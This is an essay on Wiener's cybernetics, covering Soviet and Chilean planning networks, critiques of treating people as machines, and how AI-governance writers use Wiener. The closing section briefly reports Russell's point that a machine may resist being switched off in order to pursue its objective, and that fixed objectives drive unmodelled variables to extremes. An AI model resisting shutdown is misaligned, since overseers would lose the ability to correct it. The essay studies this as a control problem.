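Medicine can upset an old balance between births and deaths. A hypothetical country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people takes almost 350 years to double its population. If medicine cuts the deaths to 15 and births stay at 40, the population doubles in about 28 years. The same customs of having large families that once kept the population from shrinking now make it grow rapidly.

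Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were trying to fix permanently the ideas of a period long past. Karl Marx wrote in the middle of the first industrial revolution and Adam Smith at an earlier stage of it, whereas Wiener believed he was living well into the second. He thought rigidity itself did more harm than any particular form of it.

Wiener presented the argument to Soviet readers in "Science and Society", an article in the Moscow philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii* (1961). He argued that science contributes to a community's homeostasis, but that each generation or so must reassess that contribution. The journal printed the article with a considerably longer one that criticized it from a strictly Marxist standpoint. Wiener had expected this, and he thought an American journal would have reacted almost as strongly because of its own prejudices. He described his position as "neither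 pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity".

Wiener had expressed this idea before. In the closing pages of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described freedom of opinion as crushed between the "two rigidities" of the Church and the Communist Party. He accused American conservatives of building another rigidity, which copied the methods of both without the faith that made those methods tolerable to believers.

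Antirigidity is easier to agree with than to apply. Someone who saves for a pension over forty years needs the rules to stay the same throughout. Wiener asked for continual reconsideration, which can leave a rule unchanged, but he did not say who should review the rules or by what standard.

Wiener was also too even-handed between the United States and the Soviet Union. By his own reasoning, rigidity is the danger, and the form of a society affects how rigid it can become. It therefore matters a great deal whether critics can publish, organise and vote a government out. American critics in 1961 could do all of these things, though some had suffered badly for it in the previous decade, and Soviet critics could not.

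### Short runs and changing rules

For the rest of his life, Wiener objected that social statistics cover too short a period of stable conditions. TECFA, a unit at the University of Geneva, quotes the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where he gives the example that steel industry statistics from before and after the Bessemer process do not belong in the same series. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he added that even one aluminium skyscraper would affect later demand for structural steel. He thought the rules of the economic game changed in important ways about every ten years.

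Suppose an economy's growth varies from year to year by about 3 percentage points around its average. An estimate of that average from ten years of figures has a typical error of almost 1 point. Halving the error takes forty years of figures, and by Wiener's estimate the rules will have changed several times by then. Engineers working on the anti-aircraft predictor did not have this problem because they could record many flights by similar aircraft.

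Large shocks make the problem worse. Wiener cited recent work by Benoit Mandelbrot, who found that commodity prices jump much more wildly than a bell curve predicts. Mandelbrot's estimates for cotton imply that halving the error of an average takes about 5.4 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the usual theory.

Wiener also pointed out that social scientists disturb what they study. Astronomers do not affect the stars they observe, but an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the market, and no community that anthropologists have visited is ever quite the same again. He concluded that results in the social sciences would never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places. He thought economists who applied calculus to quantities they could barely define were copying the physics of 1850, and he called precise formulae for such quantities "a sham and a waste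 of time".

### Whether he can hold both positions

Wiener used the vocabulary of feedback to diagnose whole societies, but he also called the social sciences a "bad proving ground" for cybernetics. These positions are more compatible than they first appear, because correcting an error requires much less knowledge than forecasting one. A gun with feedback still reaches its target when grease halves its movements, even if nobody has measured the grease. A town council can repair roads when residents complain without having forty years of data on potholes. And if the rules of the economy change every ten years, that is a reason to keep checking whether a policy still works.

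Correction does need some knowledge, however. People have to agree on what counts as an error, and they have to know roughly how strong the correction is and how late it comes, or it may make the swings larger. A central bank faces this difficulty when it changes interest rates, and it has to estimate the delays from the short, changeable data that Wiener distrusted. So his warning also applies to feedback, though less strongly than to prediction.

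Wiener's treatment of markets fails his own test. He declared them "strictly subject" to the theory of games and drew a sweeping conclusion from an abstraction that he called, a page later, a perversion of the facts. His claims about the press are safer because he argues only that a society will correct itself badly if interested parties control the information it receives.

Wiener recommended testing cybernetic ideas in engineering and biology before applying them to society, and he still considered the comparison between the body politic and a living body useful. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, whom he thanked in *God and Golem, Inc.*, was among those who developed the comparison further. But the fact that a method works on guns and muscles doesn't prove that it works on an economy. Planners in the Soviet Union and Chile tried to test cybernetic methods directly on their economies.

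### The Soviet network that nobody built

Soviet writers at first denounced cybernetics. According to Nautilus, an early press attack came from the writer Agapov, who had not read Wiener's book and relied on an issue of *Time*. A 1954 Soviet philosophical dictionary called the subject a "reactionary pseudoscience". *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* describes a complete reversal in the decade after Stalin's death, when scientists, philosophers and officials came to regard cybernetics as the science best fitted to build communism. The journal *Voprosy Filosofii* printed an attack on cybernetics in 1953 and published Wiener in 1961.

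Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, was one of the converts. He found *Cybernetics* in a restricted library in 1951 and, according to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), realised that computers could do more than calculate and might help manage whole economic complexes. In 1959 he proposed that the armed forces' computers should also serve the civilian economy through a national network. The army did not want to share them. Kitov lost his post and, for a time, his Party membership.

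Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, developed a much larger plan in the 1960s, later known as OGAS, the national automated system for managing the economy. The network would have had three levels: a centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would see what factories were producing in time to adjust deliveries, instead of months later. Glushkov warned that without automation, planning would occupy almost the whole adult population by 1980. He also warned that the network would cost more than the space and atomic programmes together.

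In October 1970 the Politburo declined to approve the full plan, accepting computer centres but not the national network to join them. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, and his ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each had reason to fear a network that the other might run. Ministries and factories then installed thousands of separate systems, many of which could not exchange data. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames this failure largely on unregulated competition between Soviet institutions.

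That outcome fits Wiener's claim about the means of communication fairly well. Every ministry wanted better information but also wanted to control its own, because an office is hard to overrule when only it knows the figures. But nobody built the network, so its history can't show whether planning by computer would have worked.

There is reason to doubt that a faster network would have fixed Soviet planning. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month and its manager earns a bonus for exceeding his target. He will report a capacity of 100, receive a target of 100 and make 102. Soviet managers were notorious for this. A faster network would have sent the false figure to Moscow sooner, but the plan would still have given the manager no reason to report 120.

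### Cybersyn

Chile built more with far less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government, which took office in November 1970, had nationalised so many firms that it struggled to manage them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Beer came that November, and the project he designed became known as Cybersyn. *Allende la informatica y la revolucion* (Riviere, 2010) begins its account of computing under Allende with Dubarle's article, but Beer wanted factories to solve their own problems wherever they could, rather than have a machine make the decisions.

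Cybersyn had four parts:

| Part | What it was for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex machines that linked firms to Santiago | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | A program that looked for trouble in production figures | Ran on data from some firms |
| CHECO | A simulation of the Chilean economy | Experiments only |
| Operations room | Seven chairs facing screens, for discussing decisions | A working prototype |

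Clerks sent figures by telex, and a single mainframe processed them. Beer reduced the figures to ratios. If a mill produces 60 tonnes but could produce 80 with what it has and 100 without its bottlenecks, its productivity is 60/80 = 0.75 and its latency is 80/100 = 0.8. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.6. A manager can see from the two ratios whether to run the mill better or to invest in it.

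Cyberstride used a new statistical method to judge whether an unusual figure was chance variation, a single bad day, a lasting drop or the start of a trend. If it found a problem, the warning went to the firm first, and higher officials heard of it only if the firm failed to solve it within an agreed time. Cyberstride mostly avoids Wiener's objection about short runs, because it compared each firm with its own recent past and did not have to forecast the economy. CHECO did try to model the economy, and Beer reported that nobody was eager to rely on its results.

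The simplest part, the telex network, turned out to be the most useful. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to the government went on strike, threatening to halt the supply of food and fuel. Officials used the network to learn where goods were short, which roads were open and where trucks were available. This was feedback in which people read the messages and chose the corrections. The network helped the government keep supplies moving, but the strike ended only in November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet.

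Cybersyn was less impressive in everyday operation. Eden Medina, whose *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the main history of the project, reports that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms, with roughly half of the sector's revenue, had joined to some degree. She also describes a cement-factory manager who saw that he was running out of coal and went to the mine to arrange more, several days before Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage reached him.

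Beer hoped that workers would help design the models of their own factories, but the engineers mostly consulted managers. In January 1973 the British *Observer* wrongly reported that a computer was running Chile, and opposition papers took up the theme. But the strike had shown that Wiener's concern was real. The government used the network to defeat an organised group of its opponents, and whether people saw this as keeping the country fed or as controlling people depended largely on which side they were on. A different government could have used the same telex machines for worse purposes.

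Cybersyn could not have settled the conflict over who should own the factories, and it did little about the price controls, foreign pressure and shortages that were wrecking the economy. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died in the presidential palace. Flores spent three years in prison. The new rulers had no use for the seven-chair operations room and dismantled it before anyone had run the economy from it.

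## Whether cybernetics treats people as parts of a machine

Chileans disagreed about whether Cybersyn helped people or controlled them. Some critics object to cybernetics itself, not just to any one project. They argue that describing people and machines in the same terms makes it easier to manage people as machines, whatever Wiener wanted.

Describing people and machines in the same terms does not by itself lead to treating them the same way. A lift with a limit of 600 kilograms can carry eight people who weigh 75 kilograms each, or twelve 50-kilogram sacks of cement. Engineers measure both loads in kilograms, but people still treat passengers differently from cement because they know more about passengers than their weight. The critics therefore have to show that cybernetics leads people to disregard this knowledge, or that people in power have used cybernetics to push it aside.

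### The pilot and the gunner

Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, traces the problem to the anti-aircraft predictor. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) starts with a letter from September 1940 in which Wiener asked Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, for "some corner of activity" where he could be useful.

In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) compare Wiener's enemy with two others: the Japanese, whom the Allies often pictured as subhuman, and the people on the ground, with whom bomber crews far above felt no connection. Wiener's enemy was a rational opponent whom the gunners could not question, so they had only the plane's movements to go on. If it rocked from side to side every two seconds, the calculation was the same whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or the wind.

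Wiener then described the Allied gunner in the same way, although someone could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. In passages reproduced on Hypothesis (2022), a website for annotating texts, Galison traces the idea from the gunner to the heart and the sense of limb position, then to humans in general and finally to nature. He concludes that the cybernetic picture of the enemy became the basis for how we understand ourselves.

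Some of his best evidence comes from outside gunnery. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether circuits could reproduce mental functions other than intention. Wiener was willing to take them one by one, and Boring gave him a list of fourteen.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the cyberneticists' definition of purpose covered almost everything. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite state at a definite time, but nobody thinks that was its purpose. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that such a clock, unlike a guided missile, has no negative feedback. In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled* (1999), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles points out that this reply depends on how the devices work inside, which Wiener and Rosenblueth's original method was supposed to ignore.

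In the same reply, Wiener and Rosenblueth wrote that people do not differ from machines as objects of scientific enquiry. They considered it irrelevant to science whether machines are or can be like people in some deeper sense. This supports the claim that cybernetics leaves out much of what distinguishes people. But they were writing about a method of study. A physiologist can study the heart as a pump and still ask the patient's permission before operating on it, so using the method does not require treating people as machines.

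### What a military origin can explain

Galison argues that the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices is "indissolubly tied to their genealogy". But the devices had more than one source. Engineers at Bell Laboratories worked on negative feedback in amplifiers before the war, and the physiologist Walter Cannon had already named homeostasis. Hayles, drawing on the historian Otto Mayr, goes back to the eighteenth century, when ideas of self-regulation helped people imagine markets and governments that worked without central command. Self-regulation therefore had a liberal political history long before it was used to aim guns.

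In *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, Geoghegan (2012) describes a civilian route by which cybernetics also reached the human sciences. He argues that programmes sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation and other institutions influenced the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss as they tried to turn their fields into sciences of communication.

Galison answers that weapons, unlike governors and thermostats, could have started a cybernetic age. This plausibly explains how fast the ideas spread. By the end of the war, thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with feedback and black boxes, and they understood at once what Wiener was talking about. It is less convincing as an explanation of what the ideas mean, because the military did not want Wiener's version. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, his contract lapsed because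 the work did not seem practical enough.

Galison does not think the military origins of cybernetics determine everything about its later uses. In the interview he says that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, but that someone who wears one today is not endorsing the camps. He also mentions the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to understand social life and had no wish to attack anyone. But he warns people who adopt cybernetics as a philosophy that they may take on more of its military outlook than they intend.

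He had in mind writers such as the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who saw something liberating in cybernetics. If biologists describe a body as a system that people can modify, they have less reason to claim that women or members of any race have a fixed nature. Galison replies that Wiener considered power and control central to the subject. Both can be right, since a description that weakens one kind of prejudice may still be useful to someone who wants control.

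One way to judge a black-box model of a person is to ask whether the reason for using it still applies. Wiener treated the pilot as a black box because he could not talk to him. A doctor who records a patient's tremor can also ask how it affects her life, and a manager who sees that a worker has slowed down can ask why. A manager who looks only at the output figures is treating the worker as Wiener treated the pilot, even though the two of them can talk. But he may do this because figures are easy to get, and he may never have heard of cybernetics.

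### The self that Wiener wanted to keep

Hayles thinks Wiener's theory conflicted with his values. He believed in what she calls the liberal self, a free, rational individual who acts for himself. But cybernetics defines a system by the messages that flow through it, which makes it hard to say where a person ends. Bateson used to ask his students whether a blind man's cane is part of the man. The cane gives him essential information about the street, so on a cybernetic view the two form one system.

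Wiener went far toward treating people as parts of a machine. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he grouped machines with living things as pockets of order. Since the body constantly replaces its material, he thought a person's identity lay in a pattern: "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves."

This does not refute the liberal idea of the self, since a person whose tissues change can still refuse an order, and a blind man with a cane can still decide where to walk. But the theory gives no reason to protect either of them. It describes a pattern that keeps itself going, and a tyrant's police force may also be such a pattern, so Wiener had to take the value of freedom from outside the theory.

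In a chapter on mental illness in *Cybernetics*, Wiener compared some disorders to a computer stuck in an endless loop. An engineer might clear the machine, jolt it with a large electrical impulse or disconnect a faulty part. Wiener likened these remedies to sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. Lobotomy was then in fashion, partly, he suspected, because it made patients easier to look after. He added that "killing them makes their custodial care still easier". Although he described patients and machines in the same terms, he still objected when doctors put the convenience of the institution first.

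In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's bad machines are usually rigid and use people as "cogs and levers and rods", while his good machines adapt to new circumstances, as people do. Hayles's most damaging argument is that this distinction let him distance his own work from everything he disliked about machines. His anti-aircraft predictor, however, was adaptive, and its purpose was to kill pilots.

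She is less fair about Wiener's politics. She writes that he foresaw the automatic factory but offered no remedy beyond the platitude that people must not let machines take over. In fact, he had offered Walter Reuther two specific, though seriously flawed, plans and his own unpaid help.

Hayles's account of why Wiener would not extend cybernetics to the social sciences is also doubtful. In the last chapter of the 1948 *Cybernetics*, Wiener imagines himself in the woods with an "intelligent savage" who shares no language with him. Each learns what interests the other by noticing what he looks at. Hayles reads this as a disguised erotic fantasy in which Wiener recovers the control over himself that his theory threatens. She is right that the "savage" has no voice in the story. But Wiener said that social statistics come in short runs and that investigators disturb what they study, and these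 reasons explain his caution without a hidden motive. A letter or draft would be better evidence of such a motive than a choice of metaphor.

### Robots, monads and secrets

On 5 May 1950, students at MIT performed *R.U.R.*, the Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot". Wiener spoke the prologue and brought a motorised buggy called Palomilla, which steered towards his torch and repeatedly drove into the stage curtain. In *Robot Makes Free* (2023), Nemenyi uses the performance to ask what Wiener meant by a robot.

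In Čapek's play, robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood, and the word "robot" comes from a root meaning forced labour. Wiener preferred "automatic machine" and avoided calling machines autonomous. An automatic machine moves by itself, but somebody else chooses its purpose. By this definition a human being can also be a robot, if others choose all his purposes. Nemenyi therefore concludes that Wiener was mainly concerned with "humans using others as if they were machines". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener compared the gadget worshiper's ideal subordinates to the robots of the play.

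So far this reading fits the texts very well. It also counters much of the charge against cybernetics, because on this reading Wiener's vocabulary helps to identify the abuse. Anyone who says that a firm uses its staff as machine parts needs some idea of what a machine part is and what else a person might be.

Nemenyi then makes a more ambitious argument about Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, whom Wiener called the patron saint of cybernetics. Leibniz thought the world consisted of simple substances called monads. Each perceives the whole universe, some parts clearly but most dimly. Monads never affect one another, because God has coordinated them in advance. Wiener compared them to figures that dance on top of a music box. One monad dominates another only in the sense that it perceives more clearly.

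According to Nemenyi, Wiener let the monads communicate. A being that perceives more can then really control one that perceives less, and each has a reason to hide its plans and send false messages. Nemenyi calls the resulting general struggle a "cryptowar". Those who lose it become predictable, and others can use them as automatic machines.

Leibniz influenced Wiener, who wrote about Leibniz's theory of perception in an encyclopedia article as early as 1918–1920. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener discussed James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, and compared the being's eventual confusion to the vertigo of one of Leibniz's monads when it no longer perceives clearly. But Nemenyi is the one who derives control from Leibniz's idea of domination; Wiener does not do so in the passages Nemenyi quotes.

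Nemenyi's picture of a general war is also bleaker than Wiener's view. It fits Wiener's remarks about knaves and fools in the market, but he did not think that all communication was like that. He distinguished a Manichean opponent, who bluffs and changes tactics, from an Augustinian one, such as nature, which may be hard to understand but does not cheat. Chess players and fighter pilots face the first kind, and scientists mostly face the second. People also often benefit from sharing information. If one neighbour knows when the bus leaves and another knows that the road is closed, both are better off after they talk.

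### Government by feedback

Tiqqun care much less about what Wiener intended and treat cybernetics as a way of governing. An essay from the Institute of Network Cultures quotes their claim that cybernetics is "a political hypothesis, a new fable" that replaced liberalism after the Second World War. In their account, the liberal view that individuals pursue their own interests under common laws gave way to the view that a government can program and reprogram behaviour, and that each person's actions serve the survival of a system. Governing then means connecting people, objects and machines, and keeping information moving in a form that somebody can control.

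Such a government does not need to silence people, because the more they say about themselves, the more it knows and the better it can adjust. According to the same essay, some disorder, and even resistance, can also give it useful information.

This makes Hayles's objection to Wiener's test of rigidity more serious. Wiener attacked organisations in which every order comes from above and no information goes back up, but a flexible organisation can also control people. The publisher Tim O'Reilly has praised Uber and Airbnb as models of "algorithmic regulation", in which ratings serve much of the purpose of government rules. Suppose a driver averages 4.7 stars over 100 trips. Ten passengers, angry about a fare that he did not set, then give him one star each. His average falls to (470 + 10)/110 = 4.36, and if the company drops everyone below 4.6, he loses his work. The company receives plenty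 of feedback and responds to it quickly, but the driver has no say in what the ratings measure or what the cutoff is.

Wiener also objected to organisations that do not use people "in their full right as responsible human beings". This is a better test, and the driver could fairly complain of such treatment. But Wiener never explained how it related to the test of flexibility, and he often wrote as if flexibility were enough.

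Other writers went further than Wiener. The German engineer Hermann Schmidt held that everything controllable must be controlled and the rest made controllable. According to an essay from the Institute of Network Cultures, Karl Deutsch linked a country's level of democracy to the amount of measurable communication in it, whatever the messages are about. Wiener counted only information that changes what people do. The consultant Parag Khanna approves of touchscreens in Singapore on which citizens rate public toilets and passport checks. The essay calls rating a service a poor substitute for political argument.

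The essay presents these schemes as new versions of cybernetic politics, but many of the links it draws show resemblance rather than influence. A town that inspects restaurants after customers complain also governs by feedback, even if its officials have never read Wiener. Tiqqun's description may be accurate even if cybernetics did not cause what it describes.

### Dissent in America, psychiatry in Britain

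Steve Heims answered the charge with a double biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980). The two mathematicians worked on overlapping ideas about machines and brains, but after the war von Neumann advised the government on nuclear weapons and missiles and joined the Atomic Energy Commission, while Wiener refused military work. In a letter that Galison quotes, Wiener wrote of "an acute attack of conscience" after the atomic bomb. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's later biography also presents him as a dissenter from military and corporate power.

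The comparison shows that someone could hold these ideas and reject the politics that critics associate with them, but it doesn't show how others used the ideas after Wiener published them. He worried about that use, and wrote that he knew no way to publish without making his work available to the most powerful people. Hayles notes that cybernetics became more entangled with military projects after the war, despite Wiener's efforts.

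In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the sociologist and historian Andrew Pickering argues that British cybernetics grew mainly out of psychiatry and had a different outlook. He returned to the subject in "Cybernetics in Britain", a chapter in a 2023 collection edited by the philosopher Yuk Hui.

One of Pickering's main examples is the homeostat, which W. Ross Ashby built in 1948, partly from surplus bomb-control equipment. It had four units that sent currents to one another. If a unit's current went outside its limits, a switch changed that unit's setting at random, and this continued until all four settled down. With 25 positions on each switch, there were 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and nobody had to specify in advance which ones would work. Pickering sees this as a model of how to live in a world too complicated to know fully, by trying things and adapting to what happens. Stafford Beer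 took the idea further and tried to use pond life to control a factory.

If Pickering is right, much the same ideas had more than one origin, and anti-aircraft guns alone cannot fully explain their meaning. Similarly, the homeostat contained bomb-control parts, but their military origin does not fully explain what the machine meant. Still, a different origin did not make British cybernetics harmless. As Pickering acknowledges, Ashby and the brain researcher Grey Walter worked among psychiatrists who gave patients electric shocks and operated on their brains, and those patients often had less power than Galison's gunner.

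### How to tell the texts from the uses

Part of the charge that cybernetics treats people as parts of a machine rests on Wiener's own books and articles. He described people and machines in the same terms, and his main test for a bad organisation does not identify a flexible one that controls people. Close reading of Wiener cannot establish the historical claim that cybernetics led managers and governments to treat people as machine parts.

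Employers thought of workers as parts of a machine before cybernetics existed. Frederick Taylor was timing American factory workers with a stopwatch in the 1880s. In "The System", a story that Čapek wrote with his brother Josef in 1911, a factory owner declares that "The worker must become a machine", as Nemenyi notes. At most, cybernetics gave employers better equipment or a more respectable vocabulary.

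Historical records can show whether cybernetics influenced a particular system. Kitov read *Cybernetics* before he proposed his computer network, and Beer called himself a cyberneticist, so historians can connect cybernetics to the Soviet and Chilean projects. For a rating system, they would need design documents that show where its makers got the idea and which alternatives they rejected. If the documents discuss only costs and customer complaints, cybernetics is probably a poor explanation.

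Comparing firms would help separate the effect of describing people as parts of a machine from the effect of who holds power over them. Suppose two firms install the same rating software, but only one lets its drivers contest ratings and vote on the cut-off. If drivers fare much better at that firm, the description matters less than who controls the standard by which drivers are judged.

Researchers could also test the effect of the vocabulary directly by giving 200 managers the same facts about an employee whose mistakes have risen from 2 to 5 in every hundred orders. Half would read about a component whose error rate has increased, and half about a woman who is making more mistakes. If the first group more often chose to replace her and the second more often asked what was wrong, the critics would have evidence that the description itself does harm, even when used by people who have never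 heard of Wiener.

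## How writers on AI governance use Wiener

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a problem from Wiener about how engineers design machines. Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz are more concerned with who can object once a machine is in use. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and the political economist Milton Mueller start from the larger question of how a whole society steers itself. All of them can cite Wiener, but his texts support some of their conclusions much better than others.

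### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell relies on Wiener's warning, in the 1960 article, that people had better be sure of a machine's purpose if they cannot interfere with it later. His chapter in Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 essays on AI, is titled "The Purpose Put into the Machine", a phrase from the same sentence of Wiener's.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which engineers give a system a fixed objective to optimise. He expects this model to become less and less tenable outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had explained that a small omission can do great harm because a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values.

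Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labour a day to divide between making bottles and maintaining its machinery, and each hour spent on bottles yields ten of them. If the objective counts only bottles, the best plan gives maintenance no time, even though ten hours of it would reduce output by only a tenth. This happens because maintenance and production compete for labour. If maintenance used no labour, cutting it would not yield any more bottles.

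Wiener's text strongly supports this diagnosis, and Russell tells some of the same stories, including the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener compared the machine to a slave without explaining why a machine would have wishes of its own. Russell supplies a reason in *Possible Minds*, where he warns that a machine may have a motive to preserve itself simply because it can't achieve its objective once somebody has switched it off.

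Russell's remedy is a machine that does not know the true objective and has to learn it. The Future of Life Institute explains the idea as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot's only purpose is to make a person happy, but it has to learn what she wants by watching her. If she drinks coffee every morning, it infers that coffee matters to her and starts making it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that this uncertainty would make machines easier to control and more deferential.

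For example, a household robot might estimate a 70 per cent chance that its owner wants a pile of papers thrown out. Throwing them out is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, the average rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A robot that was certain of the answer would gain nothing by asking.

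People make mistakes, however. Let *p* be the robot's confidence and *r* the chance that the owner judges correctly. Then

value of asking = 10(*p* + *r* − 1), value of acting = 10(2*p* − 1)

and asking is better only when *r* is greater than *p*. The robot defers as long as its owner is more reliable than it is confident. This brings back Wiener's worry about machines that people cannot understand in time. With such a machine *r* is low, and the machine has little reason to wait for an answer. Russell's design therefore still needs people who can check what the machine proposes.

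It also needs people with decent purposes. Russell treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about what people want. But when Wiener refused to help with guided missiles in 1947, he objected to their purpose itself, which nobody had misstated. He would still have objected to a missile that had learned its owners' preferences perfectly.

### When there is no preference to discover

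In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt that a machine can always learn the right objective. They distinguish uncertainty, where an answer exists but the machine lacks it, from indeterminacy, where people have not settled on an answer. A navigation program may be uncertain whether a driver prefers the fast route or the scenic one. But if a village and a haulage firm disagree about whether lorries should use the main street, the program can't settle the matter by observing lorries.

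Dobbe and colleagues explain the difference with an old puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. Some philosophers hold that this happens at an exact number of grains, even if nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with preference learning, which looks for a hidden answer. They connect refusal, the outright rejection of a system, with the view that the world contains no such boundary. They compare attempts to agree on measures of fairness to a third view, that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one.

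The parallels are rather loose. An engineer can use people's behaviour as a rough guide without believing in a hidden exact answer. The practical criticisms are stronger. A machine may have to spy on people to learn their preferences, refusing a system leaves open what to build instead, and a measure of fairness can leave out what people meant by fairness.

Dobbe and colleagues borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally, but neither is better and they are not simply equal. People then have to deliberate, and developers need to hear from those who disagree with the plan. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as the form of feedback specific to democracy. They conclude that AI safety is "rediscovering cybernetics on new ground".

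### Getting out of a facial recognition system

One of their examples is a public facial recognition system. They ask whether people can leave it (exit) or change it (voice), using terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. They suggest that an operator could let vulnerable groups opt out, or require contractors to pass on a user agreement to everyone whose data they use.

A city might put the system in its railway stations to find wanted people. The first dispute would be about what "wanted" means, since the police may include people with unpaid fines while passengers have murderers in mind. The city then has to choose which photographs to use and how close a match must be before an officer stops someone.

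Suppose the city accepts one false match per thousand passengers and gets these results on an ordinary day:

| Passengers | Number | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 90,000 | 45 | 0.05% |
| Minority group | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 95 | 0.095% |

A tenth of the passengers suffer more than half of the false matches, but the operator has no reason to change anything because it finds the overall rate within the limit. A program that learned from behaviour might count these passengers' continued use of the station as acceptance, even if they have no other way to get to work. A passenger who complains that the average is the wrong measure gives the operator information it was not collecting, which is the kind of feedback Dobbe and colleagues want. The city could apply the limit to each group separately, but if it met the limit by requiring closer matches,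 it would miss more of the people it is looking for.

Exit is hard to provide because the cameras must recognise a woman who has opted out before they can leave her out, so the city has to scan her face and keep a record of it. She can avoid this only if there is an entrance without cameras. The user agreement is weaker still, because it tells passengers about the system but gives them no way to change it. It therefore fails Dobbe and colleagues' own test for voice, which is whether people can make proposals and whether anyone tries them. A passengers' board with the power to set the limit would pass. Dobbe and colleagues also say that developers should keep open the option of not building a system.

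Dobbe and colleagues cite Wiener for the idea that feedback lets people keep examining the relation between actions and goals. His technical account of feedback does not cover examining the goals themselves. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting, but nothing in it revises the setting. His political writing supports them better, because he protested against organisations in which orders only travel downwards and wanted people to rethink their purposes "again and again". He did not say who should have the right to object or what should happen when the objectors lose, so Dobbe and colleagues have to rely on theories of democracy for that.

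### Who steers a society

Deutsch taught at MIT at the same time as Wiener. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), he proposed treating government less as a problem of power and more as one of steering, which he thought depended on communication. He used four quantities to describe the pursuit of a moving goal. Load is how fast the goal moves, lag is the delay before a correction, gain is the size of the correction, and lead is how far ahead the steersman can predict.

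A benefits office shows how they fit together. Weekly claims rise by 1,000 every week, and each week the office adds capacity equal to a fraction *g* of the latest shortfall it knows about. The shortfall settles at 1,000/*g*, because the office is then adding 1,000 a week, enough to match the rise. If the figures are up to date and the office corrects half the shortfall, it stays 2,000 claims behind. If the figures arrive five weeks late, the limit on *g* is 0.28, as it is for a gun with the same delay, so correcting half would produce growing swings. At a safer 0.2, the office stays 5,000 claims behind. It can close the gap only by predicting the rise and adding capacity in advance.

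Deutsch's four quantities fit the kind of problem Wiener had worked on with anti-aircraft guns. But Wiener would not have treated power as secondary, since he kept asking who controlled the messages. Deutsch comes closer to him when he says that power is the ability to afford not to learn. A minister who does not need the claimants' votes can leave them waiting, much as the rich, in Wiener's view, could protect themselves from hunger and criticism.

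Milton Mueller, in *Control*, rejects the picture of a steersman altogether. A firm is supposed to have a definite objective, so it is somewhat like a machine, but a society consists of many people who want different things. Mueller relies on Wiener's statement that one can understand society only through its messages, and on Wiener's protest against organisations in which all orders come from above. He infers that the people under control should also control those in charge, through feedback.

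Mueller is right that Wiener never presented cybernetics as a technology of social control. He also cites *God and Golem, Inc.* for the view that cybernetics applies to sociology and economics. Wiener did hold that view, but he also considered the social sciences a "bad proving ground" for cybernetics.

Mueller's strongest example is Cyberfolk, which Stafford Beer planned alongside Cybersyn. Each Chilean home would have had a dial for people to show how happy they were with a policy or a televised speech. Mueller asks how the readings would have become laws and whether they would have bound officials. The readings would also have been hard to interpret. If 30 of 100 households think rent controls are too strict, 30 think they are too weak and 40 are content, the dials show 60 unhappy households, and the minister can't tell from them whether to tighten the controls or relax them.

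People have also used cybernetics to support opposite economic systems. According to Mueller, the Polish economist Oskar Lange invoked Wiener to argue that the principles of automatic regulation in machines also apply to a planned economy. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, notes that Friedrich Hayek, a famous opponent of planning, thought cybernetics described the market mechanism very well. A system corrects its errors through feedback, which either a planner or prices can supply. Wiener himself distrusted both governing machines and free markets.

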